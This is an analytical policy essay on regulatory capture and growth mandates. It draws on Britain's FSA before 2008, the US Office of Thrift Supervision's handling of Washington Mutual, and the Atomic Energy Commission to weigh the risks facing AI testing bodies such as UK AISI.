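The expected loss is 0.2 × 27 = 5.4, which is more than 4, so the body stays silent. If a law guaranteed its access, the expected loss would be zero and the same staff would publish the same finding. This illustration does not depend on a promotional mandate, or even on growth language.

The answer depends heavily on the chance and length of exclusion. The body would publish if the chance of exclusion were below about 15%, since 4 ÷ 27 is 0.148. It would also publish if exclusion lasted only the following year, because the expected loss would then be 0.2 × 2.7, or 0.54. UK AISI's interruption in September 2026 lasted 17 days, which suggests that exclusion needn't be permanent, although that interruption wasn't a punishment for a report.

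Staying silent to protect access can also be self-defeating, because part of the value of access is the chance to publish what it reveals. Suppose that chance accounts for 1 of the 3 a year, and private repairs account for the other 2. A body that expected never to publish would lose only 2 a year if a developer excluded it. Its expected loss from publishing would be 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, so it would do better to publish now. Staying silent makes sense only if the private repairs are worth a great deal, or if the body really will publish later.

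Growth language could make the body more or less likely to publish. Defenders argue that developers who come to value a tester for reassuring their customers may be slower to exclude it. Halving the chance of exclusion to 10% reduces the expected loss to 2.7, and the body publishes. But if ministers treat an adverse finding as a failure of the growth policy, publishing becomes worth less to the body, and if that value falls below 2.7, the body again does not publish.

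Carpenter and Moss mention models of capture by threat, in which fear of retaliation deters a regulator who wants to serve the public. In the illustration, the testers can estimate the risk themselves, so the developer doesn't need to make a threat and an investigator would find no evidence of one. By Carpenter and Moss's definition this isn't capture, since the industry did nothing, but the public still doesn't get the report. Financial dependence can have a similar effect, as with the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised.

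### Evidence about capture in AI policy

The best-known interview study of the subject, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), is now mostly of historical interest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry might capture it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, nine information management, and seven cultural capture through status. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, which is corrosive capture rather than the kind Stigler described.

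These were informed opinions about the channels of influence. They don't establish that companies changed a particular policy, which Carpenter and Moss would require. The study also came out before Britain or the United States renamed its testing body, so it can't show whether the newer framing made any difference.

More recent work has added arguments more than measurements. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms have most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn for advice to the companies, which have their own interests. The same reasoning applies to testing bodies, though one with more than a hundred technical experts should depend less on that advice than a legislature does. *Law Proofing the Future* uses the argument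 to warn against hasty legislation, so someone can worry about capture without wanting a stronger overseer.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, media companies and many other established groups, any of which might also try to influence a central regulator. A regulator that yielded to them could be too strict with AI, or strict about the wrong things.

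### Ranking the goals or separating them

A legislature that gives an agency two goals can say which comes first. The US National Park Service must provide for people's enjoyment of the parks, but only in ways that leave the parks unimpaired for future generations. Biber reads this as a clear priority for conservation, but adds that it doesn't specify how many roads and hotels are too many. Ranking the goals also doesn't make the first one easier to measure, so the agency is still drawn towards visible work. For a testing body, a duty to publish serious findings within a fixed time would probably be more effective than a general statement that safety comes first, because outsiders could check whether the body had complied.

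A legislature can also give the two goals to different agencies, which Biber says is the solution economists and political scientists cite most often. In 2002 Congress divided the American immigration service into three parts, so that the officials who helped immigrants with applications no longer shared an agency with those who enforced the law against them. Separation works badly when the goals are closely connected. Separate agencies for logging, grazing and recreation on the same land would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would face the original conflict. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Competing missions harm an agency's performance, but combining them can still be better than separating them if the tasks need coordination.

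Promoting AI and testing it look easier to separate than logging and grazing. Officials who help a hospital adopt AI need the test results but don't need to run the tests. Britain already has some of this separation, since the unit that agreed to work with Anthropic on public services was not the institute that tests Anthropic's models. Separation would not help with the access problem, though.

Another of Biber's remedies, having one agency monitor another, might help with that. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, reviews whether other agencies' projects would drive a species to extinction. Members of the public can sue to enforce the outcome, which makes the check effective but also slow and expensive. An AI equivalent might be an auditor with the right to read a testing body's unpublished reports. As a related remedy for capture, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who developed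 the theory of responsive regulation, proposed letting public-interest groups see what the regulator sees.

Defenders of growth language also argue that a body whose only purpose is safety may not last. Stigler's own reasoning supports them. The benefits of safer AI are spread over millions of people who will hardly notice them, while the costs fall on a few companies that will, so a body that only imposes costs has organised opponents and few organised supporters. Growth language can win it some supporters, but it matters who they are. Stigler thought the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the industry. Banks, hospitals and insurers that use AI lose money when a model fails, so they have a reason to want candid reports about it. A testing body that drew its support from them would have less to fear from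 publishing a bad result than one that relied on developers' goodwill.

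## Britain's Financial Services Authority before 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised British banks, insurers and tens of thousands of smaller firms before the 2008 financial crisis. The law required it to consider Britain's competitive position, and ministers urged it to supervise lightly. In September 2007 savers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank. The Treasury stopped the run with guarantees covering up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities and nationalised the bank in February 2008, according to the National Audit Office (2009). Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), a far larger bank, failed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion of share capital to prevent its collapse.

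The FSA is unusually well documented because it reviewed its own work on Northern Rock in 2008, on banking in general in 2009 and on RBS in 2011. Those reviews contain good evidence that political pressure affected supervision, but weaker evidence that the competitiveness duty caused the banks to fail.

### What the Act required

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gave the FSA four objectives: to maintain confidence in the markets, raise public awareness, protect consumers and reduce financial crime. It had to act compatibly with them "so far as is reasonably possible". The Act also listed seven matters to which the FSA "must have regard". One was "the desirability of facilitating innovation", and another included "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom". The other five were efficient use of resources, the responsibilities of firms' managers,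 keeping burdens in proportion to benefits, and two points about competition between firms.

The objectives carried more legal weight than the other matters, but they did not impose specific duties by themselves, according to HM Treasury's explanatory notes to the Act. The FSA had to carry out its general functions compatibly with them and could judge how best to balance them. Its duty to have regard to competitiveness was weaker still, because the FSA had to consider competitiveness when it made decisions but didn't have to achieve it, and could conclude that protecting consumers mattered more. This was less than a full promotional mandate, but it was more than a framing because ministers couldn't remove a legal duty just by changing their rhetoric.

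Both lists applied to the FSA's rules, codes, guidance and general policy. They did not apply directly to decisions about a single bank, so a supervisor who wanted RBS to hold more capital had no statutory duty to consider London's competitiveness first. Competitiveness could still affect the supervisor's work through general policy, such as how far to rely on a bank's own managers.

Other parts of the Act may have mattered more than the clause about competitiveness. The FSA had no separate objective for financial stability until 2010. The duty to consider the responsibilities of firms' managers is also close to the FSA's philosophy of leaving most judgements about risk to banks' boards. If the wording of the Act made supervision lenient, that duty is at least as likely a cause as the competitiveness clause.

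### From ministers' speeches to the RBS team

The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) describes the political pressure on the FSA to regulate lightly. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then Chancellor, launched a plan to reduce regulation and promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later Prime Minister Tony Blair expressed concern that heavy-handed FSA supervision was impeding innovation and business expansion. Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, replied by letter that the FSA was efficient and proportionate, noting that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the country's largest banks. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object. A year later Ed Balls, the minister responsible for the City, said that nothing should put the "light-touch, risk-based regulatory regime" at risk.

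McCarthy's letter is the best evidence for the critics' argument, since it shows the head of the FSA citing its thin staffing to Prime Minister Tony Blair as a sign of good performance. But it doesn't show that Blair caused the thin staffing, because the six supervisors were already in place when he complained.

In 2006 the FSA introduced a "regulatory dividend". A bank that had good controls and dealt openly with the FSA could expect less intensive supervision, such as fewer risk assessments, lower capital requirements or a shorter list of problems to fix. The 2011 reviewers considered this a serious mistake, because it rewarded banks for cooperation that the FSA should have demanded from all of them. RBS received the dividend in 2006 and 2007. The FSA's list of issues for the bank to fix fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007.

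The FSA also adopted a staffing policy of "fewer, better staff" in 2006. It wanted more senior managers for its most important firms and paid for them partly by reducing other posts. In February 2007 it merged the RBS team with the team for Barclays, another of the largest banks. The reviewers counted half of the merged team as working on RBS.

| Date | Staff supervising RBS |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 |
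| October 2006 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 7 |
| June 2011 | 23 |

At the end of 2007 RBS had 226,400 employees and operated in more than 50 countries. After the merger, one member of the FSA team was responsible for supervising the investment banking of both RBS and Barclays. That person left in September 2007, and the FSA didn't fill the post until the end of April 2008. The team was smallest in October 2007 because the FSA had moved people to deal with the wider crisis, so politics doesn't explain all of the staffing numbers.

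The FSA's board paid little attention to whether banks were sound. Between January 2006 and July 2007, the minutes record 61 major topics, 110 items in the chief executive's reports and 229 items from the director responsible for retail banks. Of these 400 items, seven concerned the soundness of banks. Two of the seven were about rival bids by RBS and Barclays for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and the board discussed which country's regulator would be responsible for what, not whether the bids were dangerous. The minutes may be incomplete. Some directors told reviewers they had discussed the risks informally and thought them manageable.

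The board focused mostly on how firms treated their customers. The FSA was dealing with a series of scandals over pensions, mortgages and investments, and had launched a large programme called Treating Customers Fairly. This resembles the problem Biber described, in which an agency neglects work whose results are hard to see. But the competing work here was consumer protection, not promotion of the industry, so an overseer can neglect its most important task even when it has no duty to help the firms it oversees.

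### Northern Rock and the missing meetings

Northern Rock funded its mortgages largely by borrowing from other financial institutions on wholesale money markets, while its competitors had large deposits from savers. When lending on those markets fell sharply in August 2007, the bank could not easily replace the money.

*The blame game* (Moore, 2008) lists what the FSA's internal auditors found when they examined its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. The FSA supervised important firms mainly through regular scheduled meetings, which it called "close and continuous" supervision. It held eight such meetings with Northern Rock in that period: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks had an average of 43 each in 2007 up to 9 August.

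Three heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock during the period. A department that mainly supervised insurers oversaw the bank until June 2006, and the team that took over had only one other major company, also an insurer. The FSA didn't require supervisors to give its risk panels any developed financial analysis, so a panel could easily miss how unusual the bank's funding was. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that in early 2006 a panel extended the time between major reviews of Northern Rock from two years to three. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a programme for reducing its risks.

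The auditors blamed poor execution: too little engagement with the bank, weak oversight by managers, too few staff, and failure to use the information the FSA had. The FSA's board agreed and began a programme of improvements but reaffirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation", according to the press release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. The FSA also said that better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

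The FSA lost track of a bank through its own repeated reorganisations. This is weak evidence about the competitiveness duty, because the lapse didn't help London compete and no minister had asked for it. Political pressure may have contributed by making a small supervisory staff seem acceptable, but the auditors' main findings describe ordinary mismanagement.

### RBS and 511 meetings

The FSA met RBS 511 times between January 2005 and the bank's failure on 7 October 2008, somewhat more than the average of 472 for the five largest retail banking groups. Only 119 of these were the scheduled "close and continuous" meetings, against an average of 204. The reviewers found that the supervisors had largely done what the FSA expected of them, apart from one lapse over the bank's exact capital position in March 2008, but concluded that the FSA's approach itself was wrong.

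In 2005 the supervisors correctly identified the size and rapid growth of RBS's commercial property lending as a major risk. They considered limiting the bank's commercial lending but decided, in line with the FSA's philosophy, that growth targets were a matter for the bank's executives and board. Instead, they asked RBS to improve its stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. Progress was slow, and the reviewers thought the supervisors should have reconsidered that decision. Between 2007 and 2010 RBS lost £32.5 billion on its loans, and the losses were particularly concentrated in commercial property.

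FSA supervisors also softened their findings. The FSA sent RBS's chief executive a draft of its 2005 assessment before the board received it, which was common practice, and he proposed changes. The reviewers thought the FSA should have rejected two of the changes it accepted. One may have hidden from the board that the FSA had not always found the bank's executives constructive. The other may have weakened its warning about how RBS managed the risks of its corporate lending. The assessment letter was going to the bank's own directors, not to the public, from whom a supervisor has good reason to withhold such findings because bad news can start a run.

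The FSA was just as reluctant to challenge the purchase of ABN AMRO, the largest cross-border takeover in history. RBS bid after receiving "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information about the bank in April 2007. The FSA had no formal duty to approve the deal and didn't examine it in enough detail. Its October 2007 assessment of RBS, sent just after the purchase was completed, specifically excluded the risks of the takeover.

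The FSA's supervision of RBS is a useful comparison for today's AI testing bodies because the FSA had the legal powers that UK AISI lacks, so it didn't have to be lenient to keep its access. Its findings still had little effect. Giving UK AISI statutory powers would solve its access problem, but the RBS case suggests that an overseer must also see overruling a company as part of its job.

### How much the duty explains

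Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, blamed a mistaken philosophy more than political pressure. In *The Turner Review* (FSA, 2009), he called the label "light touch" something of a caricature and said the FSA had never used the term itself. He argued that the FSA believed markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers were better judges of its risks than regulators were. Its supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had proper systems and procedures, and seldom asked whether its business was too risky.

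Many people outside the FSA shared this belief. The International Monetary Fund wrote in April 2006 that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient. Before the crisis, the price of insurance against bank defaults implied that risks across the sector were historically low, and investors pressed banks to hold less capital. These investors had their own money at stake and no duty to consider London's competitive position, so neither the Act nor ministers' speeches can explain their mistake. However, the same prices indicated that Northern Rock was riskier than other banks, which makes the FSA's inattention to it harder to excuse.

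Other countries' experience also counts against blaming light supervision for the bank failures. American supervision was much more intensive, but Turner judged that it had been no better than the British system at preventing failures. One American agency kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size, and two others provided additional staff. Spain also supervised its banks intensively, while Canada had few supervisors per bank, and both had suffered less by March 2009. Turner thought specific rules were a more likely explanation for their better results. Spanish banks had to build up reserves in good years, and Canada limited how large a bank's assets could grow relative to its capital.

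Turner compared only four countries, and looked at their styles of supervision rather than their statutes. The comparison is evidence that supervisory style did not determine which banks failed. It is much weaker evidence on whether a duty to consider competitiveness, or pressure from ministers, made British supervision lighter, though it slightly supports critics who think so. Confidence in self-correcting markets was common around the world, but the United States employed far more bank examiners than Britain. Something else must have kept British teams small, and McCarthy's letter suggests that politics was part of it. But Canada's teams were small too, so political pressure isn't the only possible explanation.

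The FSA's treatment of insurers is a better test of the Act's wording. In 2000 the insurer Equitable Life closed to new business because it could not meet guarantees it had made on pensions. The FSA then tightened its supervision of insurers' finances considerably between 2002 and 2004. It became stricter with banks too after the crisis began, pressing RBS to raise more capital in April 2008 and starting a programme to hire 280 more staff. In both cases the Act and its duty to consider competitiveness were the same as before, but a firm had recently failed.

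This suggests that the wording did not prevent strict supervision. It does not show that pressure from ministers had no effect, because their best-known demands for a light touch came in 2005 and 2006, after the FSA had tightened its rules for insurers.

In April 2004, a year before Blair's speech, the FSA decided not to consult on changes to its liquidity requirements, which are meant to ensure that banks can pay what they owe when it is due. It had acknowledged in 2003 that these requirements were deficient, and no global rules stopped it from setting stricter ones. The reviewers recorded that it made this decision partly because it gave priority to new international rules on capital, a reason unrelated to London's competitive position. They estimated that RBS would have needed at least £125 billion more in easily sold assets in August 2008 to meet the standard that regulators later agreed,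 unless it had relied less on short-term borrowing.

The political argument is stronger for what the FSA might have done between 2005 and 2007. The RBS reviewers thought it "almost certain" that a proposal for tougher capital and liquidity rules would have met extensive complaints about harm to London's competitiveness. Officials who expected such complaints might never have made the proposal. But directors at the time told the reviewers that they had shared the general belief that the system was stable, so their inaction looks more like cultural capture, or plain error, than fear of ministers.

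Almost everyone who has assigned blame had an interest in who was blamed. The FSA wrote all three reviews, and its managers looked better if ministers and a worldwide consensus had misled them. According to *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation*, Turner told a parliamentary committee that there had been political pressure and that light-touch regulation was, in retrospect, a mistake. Hoban called it "a political dogma" in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury*, but he was a minister in the government that had replaced Brown's. McCarthy's letter is more reliable than these later accounts because he wrote it before anyone needed to deflect blame.

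The competitiveness clause probably did little by itself. Political pressure plausibly helped keep supervision light and discouraged proposals for stricter rules. The mistaken belief that markets were stable was a bigger reason the FSA missed the danger. Regulators elsewhere shared that belief, so a British supervisor free of political pressure might well have missed the danger too.

The FSA had pleased ministers, but in June 2010 a new government decided to break it up and make a separate regulator responsible for the soundness of banks. A parliamentary committee warned that successful regulation depends more on "culture, focus and philosophy" than on structure, in a recommendation that the UK Government printed with its response. In 2023 Parliament gave the successor regulators a secondary objective to support international competitiveness and growth. The Global City's *Regulating for growth*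 lists it alongside their primary objectives of protecting consumers and preserving financial stability. Parliament made it secondary so that growth could not override those aims. Before then, Andrew Bailey, who was head of one of the regulators at the time, had said of the FSA's earlier competitiveness duty that "it didn't end well, for anyone", as quoted in the Transparency Task Force's *TTF Response to HM Treasury Proposals on the Future Regulatory Framework* (2022).

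## The US Office of Thrift Supervision and Washington Mutual

Before 2008, Britain's lightly staffed bank supervisors often failed to see how much danger a bank was in. Examiners from the US Office of Thrift Supervision (the Office) described the danger at Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle savings bank with more than $300 billion in assets, in writing for five years, but the Office made no serious attempt to force changes in the bank's lending. WaMu's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The case is mainly about a regulator's dependence on its industry, since the Office relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and those banks could leave for another supervisor.

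### Fees and the freedom to leave

Congress created the Office in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis. It licensed and supervised thrifts, which are savings banks whose assets are mostly mortgage loans. The Office funded its work mainly by charging thrifts regular fees, which came to $267.3 million in 2008. WaMu supplied 12% to 15% of this revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). At the 2008 level, that share is about $32 million to $40 million a year.

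An American bank chooses its supervisor when it chooses its charter, or operating licence. A thrift charter used to put a bank under the Office of Thrift Supervision. A national charter puts it under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and a state charter puts it under a state agency together with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The activities allowed under each charter once differed considerably but are now mostly the same. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that many commentators think banks now choose mainly by cost and by how accessible they expect the supervisor to be. It cites Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that became a thrift in 2007. The official inquiry into the financial crisis attributed the move to its previous supervisor's closer scrutiny of property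 appraisals and to the Federal Reserve's dislike of one of Countrywide's riskier types of mortgage.

Supporters of this system argue that competition between supervisors removes unnecessary rules and lets banks leave a supervisor that acts arbitrarily. In 1974 Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of a "competition for laxity". Fees increase that danger because a supervisor that loses a bank also loses income. If WaMu had changed its charter, the Office would have lost at least 12% of its fee revenue.

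### 545 findings and a satisfactory rating

The Office spent more hours examining WaMu almost every year, and its examiners recorded 545 findings about the bank's safety and soundness. It did not neglect WaMu in the way the British authorities neglected Northern Rock.

| Examination | Hours spent | Findings | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 148 | 2 |
| 2004 | 22,838 | 116 | 2 |
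| 2005 | 29,545 | 64 | 2 |
| 2006 | 30,784 | 45 | 2 |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 68 | 2 |
| 2008 | 31,273 | 104 | 3, then 4 |

The rating, known as CAMELS, runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It summarises a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A 2 means a bank is "fundamentally sound".

Examiners found problems with the practices that later ruined the bank. They questioned whether the incomes on loan documents were reasonable, and found miscalculated loan-to-value ratios and missing paperwork. In their 2005 report, they warned that market conditions were "masking potentially higher credit risk". In 2007 they noted that WaMu had the equivalent of 14 full-time employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers. Examiners kept repeating their findings between 2005 and 2007, while WaMu made almost $618 billion of home loans.

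When the inspectors general asked why the rating had stayed at 2, examiners replied that WaMu was making money and borrowers were repaying their loans, so a lower rating for its assets would have been hard to justify. Under the Office's own handbook, profitable loans were not sufficient evidence of safety. In practice, the Office lowered the rating only after losses had begun, to 3 in February 2008 and to 4 a week before the bank closed.

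The Office had the power to issue formal orders but never used it to make WaMu fix its lending. Its staff did not discuss enforcement action against the bank, even among themselves, until 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, published in 2011. The first informal measure was a resolution that WaMu's own regulatory relations officer drafted and its board passed in March 2008. Two of the Office's regional managers objected that the resolution required no specific corrections, but the regional director approved it.

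The second was a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank agreed to correct the problems examiners had found by set dates. At WaMu's request, the Office removed a requirement for an outside consultant to review the board's oversight, although its examiners had criticised the board for years. The Office signed the memorandum on 7 September 2008, 18 days before it closed the bank.

### Why the Office did not act

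John Reich, the Office's director from 2005 to 2009, called WaMu's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, "my largest constituent, asset-wise" in a May 2007 email quoted in American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*. Reich told the senators that "constituent" was a habit from working in Congress. That may be so, but his July 2008 email to Killinger is harder to explain. In it, Reich wrote that he would have liked to settle for a board resolution but believed the memorandum was necessary, and that "if someone were looking over our shoulders, they would probably be surprised" that the Office didn't already have one in place.

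Examiners had learned not to expect support. In 2007, one examiner who wanted to lower WaMu's rating for legal compliance wrote that she was "not up for the fight or the blood pressure problems". James Vanasek, the bank's chief risk officer in 2004 and 2005, told the subcommittee that the Office's lead examiner had done an excellent job of raising problems, but he couldn't explain why the examiner's superiors hadn't been tougher.

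The Office also let WaMu keep the record of which problems the bank had fixed, although it used its own system at other thrifts. The inspectors general picked 39 serious criticisms that looked unresolved in WaMu's records and asked the Office what had happened to them. The Office produced evidence that 16 were closed, but half of that evidence was handwritten notes. Another 16 dated from 2008 and were still open when the bank failed. For the remaining seven, the Office either had no evidence or said that newer findings about the same problem had replaced them.

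Fee dependence could explain this deference, and the Senate report says that conflicts of interest "may have" made the Office less willing to act. American Banker's *Pitiful OTS Blamed for Wamu's Fall* reports that Reich denied protecting the bank for the sake of the Office's revenue. The FDIC's behaviour is some evidence for his side, because it charged nothing for examinations yet also accepted the 2 rating until 2008, for much the same reason as the Office's examiners. In October 2007 the Office issued a formal order against WaMu over its controls on money laundering, so it could confront its largest payer. Perhaps a breach of a specific law was easier to act on than imprudent lending that was still profitable. The belief that a profitable bank must be safe probably explains much of the generous rating, but less of the gentle treatment in 2008, when the losses were obvious.

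Reich blamed the collapse on a bank run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors withdrew a net $16.7 billion in the final days. The inspectors general accepted that nobody can know whether earlier enforcement would have saved the bank, but thought its bad loans would eventually have used up its capital.

### How the Office kept the deposit insurer out

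The FDIC was well placed to provide the kind of outside check Biber suggests, because it would have to pay insured depositors if WaMu failed. It estimated in 2008 that liquidating the bank would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund.

But an agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to get the Office's permission before sending extra examiners. To get permission, the FDIC had to show that the bank was already in trouble or likely to be soon, for example because the Office had rated it 3 or worse. The inspectors general pointed out that this requirement was circular, since the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

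The Office let FDIC examiners in during 2005, but would not let them review the high-risk lending of Long Beach, WaMu's sister company. For about two months in 2006, it refused to let them in. In 2007 it admitted them but withheld the home loan files, which they wanted because they doubted the Office had examined the loans closely enough. The FDIC could have taken enforcement action itself, but it normally had to give the Office 60 days to act and then get approval from its own board, on which the Office's director sat. FDIC officials decided persuasion would be easier.

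The Office also approved inaccurate reporting by IndyMac, a California thrift. IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company in May 2008, and Darrel Dochow, the Office's top official on the West Coast, allowed it to report the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the "well-capitalized" category and delayed the FDIC's intervention, according to ProPublica's *Regulators to IndyMac No Need to Keep Accurate Books*. IndyMac failed that July at a cost of $8.9 billion. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) examined similar backdating at five other thrifts.

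Senator Tom Coburn suggested at a hearing that investors would have been better off if the Office had never existed. WaMu had raised $7 billion in 2008, and Coburn argued that investors supplied it because they trusted the Office, which knew about the bank's problems and kept quiet. The Treasury's inspector general agreed. Coburn was describing something close to what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulator. However, neither Coburn nor the inspector general cited evidence of what the investors had relied on, and investors' losses are only one part of the public interest.

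Congress abolished the Office, which merged with the Comptroller's office in October 2011. The Office had funded its staff with fees from a supportive industry, but this did not protect it once its failures became public. Many small banks reportedly then switched from federal to state charters, so abolishing one lenient supervisor did not stop banks from choosing between supervisors.

### Two examiners for the same bank

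WaMu and IndyMac are famous because they failed, and an agency can look lenient in hindsight just because its banks were unlucky. Comparing different agencies' ratings doesn't solve the problem, because risky banks may seek out lenient supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem.

After a 1994 law, most state-chartered banks had a full examination every 12 or 18 months, by state and federal examiners in turn. Both used the same rules and the same CAMELS scale. The schedule was fixed in advance, so federal examiners were no more likely than state ones to arrive when a bank was in trouble. The economists used examinations from 1996 to 2010 to estimate, in simplified form:

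*rating = the bank's usual rating + the average for all banks that quarter + β × (1 if the examiner is federal, 0 if state) + chance*

The first term controls for lasting differences between banks, and the second controls for changes in the national economy. β is then the average effect of a federal examiner on the same bank's rating. It was positive, meaning that federal examiners gave worse ratings, by about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. The gap was largest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

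Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. Most examinations left the rating unchanged, so the average effect of a single examination was small. A bank's first federal examination worsened its rating by an average of 0.07 points, and the state examination that followed reversed about 0.05 points of that.

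Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits under federal examiners. But their lending grew just as fast, which is evidence that stricter supervision does not quickly reduce credit. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, so the true gap in strictness may be larger than the measured one.

Tougher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to end up in severe distress. A one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between the two ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's crisis aid. These links are weaker evidence than the rating comparison because the rotation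 determined who examined each bank, not how lenient each state was. A weak local economy could cause both bank failures and lenient examiners.

The economists tested three explanations for the leniency:

- **Concern for the local economy** had the strongest support. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and federal ones was about 50% wider. State officials seem to have been most reluctant to crack down when jobs were scarce, which is also when banks were most likely to need it.
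- **Lack of resources** had some support. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no detectable difference.
- **Corruption, including the hope of a job in banking,** had no support. States whose examiners more often moved to financial firms were actually stricter, perhaps because those firms hired the most capable examiners.

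The last result is less certain than the others. The economists measured job moves from CVs on a networking website, and in the abstract of their 2012 draft they had written that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. The study also does not establish whether fees cause leniency. States charge banks for supervision and the two federal agencies do not charge for these examinations, but the economists had no data on what each bank paid. State examiners were more lenient with larger banks, which pay more, but those banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change charter.

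### What carries over to AI testing bodies

The fee mechanism doesn't apply to UK AISI or the US centre. Governments fund both, so they lose no revenue if a developer stops cooperating. Developers also don't choose a legal supervisor by choosing a charter.

AI developers can leave a testing body more easily than WaMu could leave the Office. WaMu could have escaped the Office only by changing its charter or selling itself, and until then it had to admit examiners. A developer can decline to send its next model, or send it first to another country's testers. Because there are so few frontier developers, a testing body also depends heavily on each one. If it received models equally from five companies, losing one would reduce its access by 20%, which is more than WaMu's share of the Office's revenue. The body might then treat a developer as a constituent even though the developer pays it nothing.

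Concern for the local economy could also affect AI testing. A testing body that answers to ministers who want AI investment resembles a state examiner in a recession, and might be gentler with domestic companies than with foreign ones. Growth policy could have this effect even if no developer lobbied. The bank evidence comes from examiners with legal powers and a common rating scale, so it suggests where to look for leniency in AI testing but not how large it would be.

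The clearest lesson is that overseers need to count the problems that get fixed as well as those they find. By 2007 the Office could have reported more than 400 findings at WaMu and rising examination hours, which would have looked like vigorous oversight to anyone who funded it for visible activity. The dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI has found similarly show that it can detect problems. To know what its findings achieved, the institute needs to keep its own record of which vulnerabilities the developer fixed and retest them rather than take the developer's word for it.

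Governments could also copy the rotation design. If British and American testers ran the same tests on the same models, or took turns with successive versions, a consistent difference between their verdicts would show which was more lenient. The governments would need to keep both sets of results. When American banks moved from joint supervision to alternating examinations, their ratings improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as the lenient examiner weakening the influence of the strict one.

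## Three US agencies that lost their promotional duty

One way to look for the effect of a promotional mandate is to follow agencies that lost one. The United States separated promotion from safety in nuclear power in 1975, in aviation (at least on paper) in 1996, and in offshore drilling in 2010 and 2011. Money, staff and public attention changed at the same times, so none of the three cases isolates the effect of removing the mandate. But they do show whether officials kept deferring to an industry after they no longer had a duty to promote it.

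### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. A 1954 law required it both to "encourage widespread participation" in atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation, according to a short history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work. Weapons and promotion took most of the AEC's attention and resources, according to another history the NRC published. The historians Mazuzan and Walker write that the AEC wanted adequate protection for the public but avoided rules that might slow the industry's growth.

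Critics complained above all that the AEC withheld bad news. In 1964 and 1965 its researchers updated an earlier estimate of the damage from a worst-case reactor accident. The new estimate was much worse, partly because reactors had become larger, and the AEC didn't release it until 1973. At hearings that began in 1972, government scientists said they doubted that emergency systems would stop a reactor core from melting, and some said their superiors had discouraged them from speaking up. In late 1973 the AEC said nothing for a month about a serious accident at the San Onofre plant in California, until the Los Angeles Times reported it.

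In memos from September 1972, AEC officials raised concerns about a type of reactor containment. Stephen Hanauer suggested that the AEC stop accepting the design. Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but replied that a ban "could well be the end of nuclear power". He also made a technical argument, that experts throughout the field accepted the design. Still, safety officials rarely cite the industry's survival in writing as a reason not to act. The Union of Concerned Scientists discussed the memos after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. That year, 23 American reactors had the same containment as those at Fukushima.

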